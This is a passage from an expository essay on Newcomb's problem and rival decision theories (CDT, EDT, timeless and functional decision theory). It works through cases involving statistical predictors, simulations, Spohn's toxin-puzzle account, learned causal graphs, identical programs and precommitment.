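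The participants must also be ignorant of certain things. Someone who knows she is in the smaller category, and that the predictor fills the box for everyone in it, knows the million is there. Under both theories, she should then take both boxes. Private knowledge can also have a weaker effect, making her doubt that the forecast works for people like her. In one of Neal's calculations, a person who knows she has a trait shared by only a fifth of the population should have only 56% confidence in a forecast that is 70% accurate. Under EDT, she should still take one box.

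Neal thinks she should take both boxes, for the same reason people accept smoking in the lesion example. Her choice and the forecast are correlated because of causes she shares with the people in the predictor's records. He imagines a town of Norwegians and Italians who differ in religion, diet and reading, where a predictor achieves 80% accuracy by some unknown means. A participant cannot tell which of these differences matters, but taking both boxes would be better whichever it was.

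The tickle defence lets an evidentialist accept smoking without accepting this reasoning, so Neal changes the example to block it. Everyone now wants to smoke and has the same beliefs, and the lesion inclines people towards a decision rule that recommends smoking, so no craving reveals the lesion before the choice. Suppose an evidentialist could pay for a test that reveals whether she has the lesion. With the figures from the first section, EDT values abstaining at −1.29 and smoking at −2.5 without the test. After the test, it would recommend smoking whatever the result. If taking the test is not itself a sign of the lesion, being tested and then smoking is worth −1, so she should pay up to 0.29 for a test whose result will not affect her choice.

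Neal finds the payment clearly irrational. Ahmed, responding to a similar argument about a genetic test in Newcomb's problem, says that the agent faces different problems before and after the test. Her act is evidence about the hidden cause only before the test, so different acts can be rational. His reply is consistent, but it does not make the payment look more sensible.

These predictors seem to meet CDT's third condition, that nothing else relevant depends on the agent's decision procedure in a way the causal model omits. The forecast depends on a participant's category and other people's past choices, and would be the same whatever conclusion she reached. A timeless decision theorist would also take both boxes, unless she thought the people in the records had been running her computation.

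### One forecast for everyone

The argument from wealth looks different when the predictor makes a single forecast for a whole population. In what Neal calls the impersonal Newcomb problem, the predictor fills every opaque box if most people would take one box, and leaves every opaque box empty otherwise. Suppose you know that 80% of people make the same choice, but not which one. If you think you are typical, taking one box makes you 80% confident that it is full.

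The table supposes that there are two such populations of equal size.

| Population | Opaque boxes | Average for one-boxers | Average for two-boxers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% take one box | Full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| 20% take one box | Empty | $0 | $1,000 |
| Both together | | $800,000 | $201,000 |

Neal concludes that nobody can taunt the two-boxers here, because within each population they leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers. The one-boxers are far ahead in the bottom row, as an evidentialist can point out, but only because most of them belong to the population with full boxes, and nobody can join that population by taking one box. The causal reply is easier to accept here than in the original problem, because the predictor has not singled anyone out for a better offer.

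### Predictors that simulate the chooser

Neal doubts that a predictor using statistics could ever be 99.99% accurate, because a person's choice might depend on a stray memory or a broken pencil. He thinks the predictor would have to simulate the person's thoughts and surroundings in detail. He also assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. The simulation would then be conscious and unable to tell that it was a simulation, so a person facing the boxes could not rule out being the simulation.

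Suppose you think you are equally likely to be the real person or the simulation, and you want the real person to get the money in either case. If you are real, taking one box instead of both loses $1,000. If you are the simulation, it causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. The expected gain is

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

With these prizes, CDT therefore recommends taking one box whenever you are more than about 0.1% confident that you are the simulation, without any backward or timeless influence. For a nearly perfect predictor, the gain from taking one box is almost $999,000 under EDT. Neal explains that there are two of you, each contributing $499,500.

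The third condition holds in this model because the simulation is an ordinary cause of the forecast. The agent is unsure only about which of two choices it is making. But the result depends on what the simulation cares about. If it cares only about itself and expects the predictor to switch it off, its choice won't affect anything it cares about. An agent with such desires should choose as if it were real, and CDT then recommends taking both boxes. Neal finds this indifference bizarre and possibly incoherent, since you are never sure that you are not the real person. Yet decision theorists usually take an agent's desires as given, and many people would care more about their own future than about the future of a stranger who thought like them.

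Neal accepts that simulating a human this well may be impossible, because quantum physics rules out copying a physical state exactly. He notes that a predictor could easily duplicate an AI running on a digital computer, but he treats that as a separate problem, in which the right choice might be different.

### Simulations that may not exist

Cooper and colleagues ask how far this approach can go. Suppose a predictor is 75% accurate. The agent can imagine that the predictor tosses a coin, then fills the box at random if it lands heads and simulates the agent if it lands tails. The agent must decide how likely it is to be the simulation. It could divide the 1/2 probability of tails equally between its two possible locations after tails, the simulation and the real world, which gives 1/4. Or it could treat all three possible locations, one after heads and two after tails, as equally likely,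 which gives 1/3. Philosophers disagree about which method is right, but CDT recommends taking one box under both, with an expected advantage of $249,250 under the first and about $332,667 under the second.

Their harder case is a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins. Theodora decides twice, with a drug to erase her memory in between, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea decides once. She gets 3 if both cooperate, 5 if only Theodora does, 0 if only Dorothea does and 2 if neither does. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she expects Theodora to cooperate on each occasion with probability

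F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Theodora would behave exactly this way if, on each occasion, she simulated Dorothea three times, followed the majority with probability 5/6, and otherwise did the opposite. Dorothea can therefore think of herself as being in one of seven places, with probability 1/7 of being the real Dorothea and 6/7 of being a simulation.

If she is herself, cooperating costs her 2. If she is a simulation, her choice matters only when the other two simulations on that occasion disagree and Theodora cooperates on the other occasion. The average gain from cooperating as a simulation works out at 4p(1 − p)F(p). CDT allows her to randomise when the two options are equally good:

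(1/7) × 2 = (6/7) × 4p(1 − p)F(p)

One solution is to cooperate about 88% of the time. This is also the best policy to have adopted beforehand, with an expected utility of about 2.19. But CDT also allows her never to cooperate, which has an expected utility of only about 2.08. If all the other simulations defect, no single simulation can change the majority, so she has no reason to cooperate.

Cooper and colleagues prove that the favourable half of this result holds quite generally. If the rest of the world depends smoothly (differentiably) on the agent's policy, there are self-locating beliefs with which CDT allows every policy that was best beforehand. Models with simulations can represent only certain polynomials exactly, but they can approximate other continuous functions as closely as one likes.

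The approach can fail if the dependence has a jump, as it would if a predictor filled the box only for agents at least 90% likely to take it alone. In some cases with jumps, no reasonable theory of self-locating beliefs always makes CDT compatible with the best policy. The theorems also require that acts on different occasions be statistically independent once the policies are fixed.

A causal decision theorist might object that Theodora is not running any simulations. Cooper and her co-authors suggest that whether an agent should identify with something may depend only on how that thing behaves. A prediction certain to match the agent's act would then count as a copy of the agent, and CDT's third condition could hold without literal simulations. If this suggestion is wrong, Dorothea has adopted false beliefs about where she might be because they lead to a good policy. In both cases, the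 approach differs from timeless decision theory because Dorothea's choice affects her own act or one simulation, but never both at once.

### A decision that comes before the forecast

Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, tries to justify taking only one box without appealing to copies or simulations. He had defended taking both boxes since 1976, but he came to think it self-pitying to complain that the predictor rewards irrationality. His solution is to distinguish the decision from the act that carries it out.

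Spohn explains this with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist will pay you $10,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow that would make you ill for a few hours. A brain scanner checks your intention, and you keep the money whether or not you drink. If you leave the decision until noon, you will have no reason to drink, and knowing this makes it hard to form the intention tonight. But Spohn thinks that really deciding tonight includes refusing to reconsider. Such a decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking. Since the money is worth more to you than a few hours of health, CDT recommends deciding to drink.

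Newcomb's problem has the same structure if the decision comes before the forecast and influences it. Setting the decision to "one box" then changes both the forecast and the later act. Every arrow in this graph is causal, so the third condition holds. Spohn still recommends smoking when a gene causes both the desire to smoke and cancer, so the model does not turn CDT into EDT. He would advise against smoking only if the desire itself caused cancer by some other route.

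The difficulty is that people in Newcomb's problem seem to decide after the predictor has filled the boxes. Spohn suggests that they were committed all along and discover their commitment by deliberating. In the same way, someone who has never thought about polar bears in Africa may have long believed there are none. He concedes that this suggestion may be the weak part of his account. Neal objects that it contradicts common sense, because people can reconsider a view and reach quite a different conclusion.

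Neal's objection seems right. If someone standing in front of the boxes can still change her mind, she has a later decision to make, and that decision cannot affect the forecast. If she can't, advice about what to decide comes too late. Spohn's treatment of the toxin puzzle avoids this problem because the scientist asks for an early decision.

### Learning the extra arrows

The post *ACDT* proposes a modified CDT in which the agent learns from experience what its choices are connected to. The agent cuts the arrows into its decision as usual, but then considers adding arrows from the decision to every other variable. It keeps the graph that gives the most accurate predictions and intervenes on that. After a few rounds of Newcomb's problem in which it tries both options, it finds that an arrow from its choice to the forecast improves its predictions, and it takes one box. It learns to cooperate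 with an identical copy in the same way, without a theory of what makes them identical.

One case shows how this differs from EDT. A rumour says that an agent's house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A truthful predictor knows whether the rumour is true and may write to ask her for $1,000. He sends the letter only if there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't. Once she has the letter, paying would be a sure sign that the house has no termites, so EDT recommends it. With enough experience of such letters, the agent in *ACDT* learns that its choices affect whether a letter arrives but not whether there are termites, so it refuses to pay.

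The drawback is that the agent may need many examples, or initial beliefs that already favour the right graph. It also cannot test a connection whose results it never sees. In a case called counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a coin and asks for $100 if it lands tails. If the coin had landed heads, he would have paid $10,000 to an agent he expected to pay on tails. A policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average before the toss, but an agent that has already seen tails refuses by default. It would pay if it chose a whole policy instead of only its present decision.

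A commenter on the post doubts that causal structure is so flexible, and suggests that the agent could just as well be unsure about the correct decision theory and try several. The post also allows the agent to learn from other agents once it has found that their experience is a guide to its own, but this carries a risk. In the smoking example, the lesion is more common among smokers, so an agent that treated other people's records as its own might conclude that smoking causes the lesion and abstain for no reason. Its own records would not mislead it, because it either has the lesion or doesn't, however often it smokes. The agent therefore has to know which others are similar enough to learn from, which is much the same problem as deciding what else runs its computation.

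An arrow from the choice to yesterday's forecast does not represent causation, so this approach does not meet the third condition with a purely causal model. Instead, it makes an adjustment close to the timeless one, based on experience.

### Twins who know which one they are

Simulation arguments rely on the agent being unsure who or where it is. A case with identical programs removes that uncertainty. Two copies of a deterministic program run on separate computers and receive the same inputs. Each can give the other $1,000,000, at no cost to itself, or take $1,000. Each wants money only for itself. CDT recommends taking, as in the earlier game between identical programs, because taking brings $1,000 more whatever the other does. But barring a malfunction, both will make the same choice, so both will get $1,000,000 or both will get $1,000.

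Nobody is predicting or simulating these programs, so neither has to wonder whether it is a simulation. Being unsure which copy it was would not help a program either, because taking would bring it $1,000 more in both cases. Neal's simulation took one box because it wanted someone else to have the money, and these programs have no such desire.

Each program can even know which one it is. Suppose one has a blue label and the other a red one, and the labels don't affect how they decide. The blue program knows it is not the red one, but their choices still match.

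A causal decision theorist who advises taking cannot blame a predictor for making a worse offer to rational agents, because each program's offer comes from another program that reasons exactly as it does. Neal holds that defecting is right in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which he compares to the impersonal Newcomb problem. That comparison is plausible for people, whose choices are correlated because of shared upbringing or culture, but less so for these programs. They may know everything about their physical causes and still be unsure what they will both do, just as someone who has examined two calculators but not done the multiplication may be unsure what both will display.

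Defenders of CDT can insist that taking the money is worth $1,000 more than giving, whatever the other program does. They would then be rejecting the third condition as a limit on the theory. That position is consistent, but two programs that follow it each end up with $999,000 less than two programs that give.

The case is most convincing when the two programs always make the same choice. If they matched only 60% of the time, giving would still have the higher evidential value, $600,000 against $401,000. But it would be much easier to believe that the two choices were separate and that each program should consider only its own.

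### Commitments instead of acts

Another proposal accepts CDT's advice about individual acts and treats the timeless answers as commitments. Suppose a blackmailer who predicts people well threatens only those he expects to pay. Everyone agrees that it would be good to commit beforehand to refusing, because he would then make no threat. Under the proposal, an agent makes one general commitment, as early as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. If it later takes one box in Newcomb's problem, it does so to keep that commitment, and it doesn't have to claim that this is the best way to get money out of the boxes in front of it.

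This makes some of the advice of functional decision theory (FDT) easier to understand. In one version of a case that the philosopher William MacAskill devised as an objection to FDT, an agent sees a bomb in the left-hand box and will die if it takes that box. If it takes the right-hand box, it will have to spend a few hours cleaning. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there only if he expected the agent to see it and take the right-hand box. FDT recommends taking the left-hand box, since agents with that policy almost never find a bomb. If dying were as bad as a trillion hours of cleaning, the policy's expected harm would equal a trillionth of an hour of cleaning.

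Someone who holds the commitment view can say that the policy was good to adopt and that carrying it out now would be a disaster. Whether people could keep such a commitment while looking at the bomb is a question for psychology.

The third condition can hold for the decision to commit even when it fails for the later act. If an agent commits before anyone examines or copies it, its commitment causes the forecast, or causes both copies to cooperate, and an ordinary causal graph represents this correctly. But CDT gives an agent no reason to commit later. Someone who first hears of the idea when the boxes are already full or empty would lose $1,000 by committing to take only one. Similarly, if two programs first consider committing after the copying, each commitment causes only one of them to cooperate. Under the proposal, these agents should act as if they had committed in time, but a causal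 decision theorist has no reason to agree.
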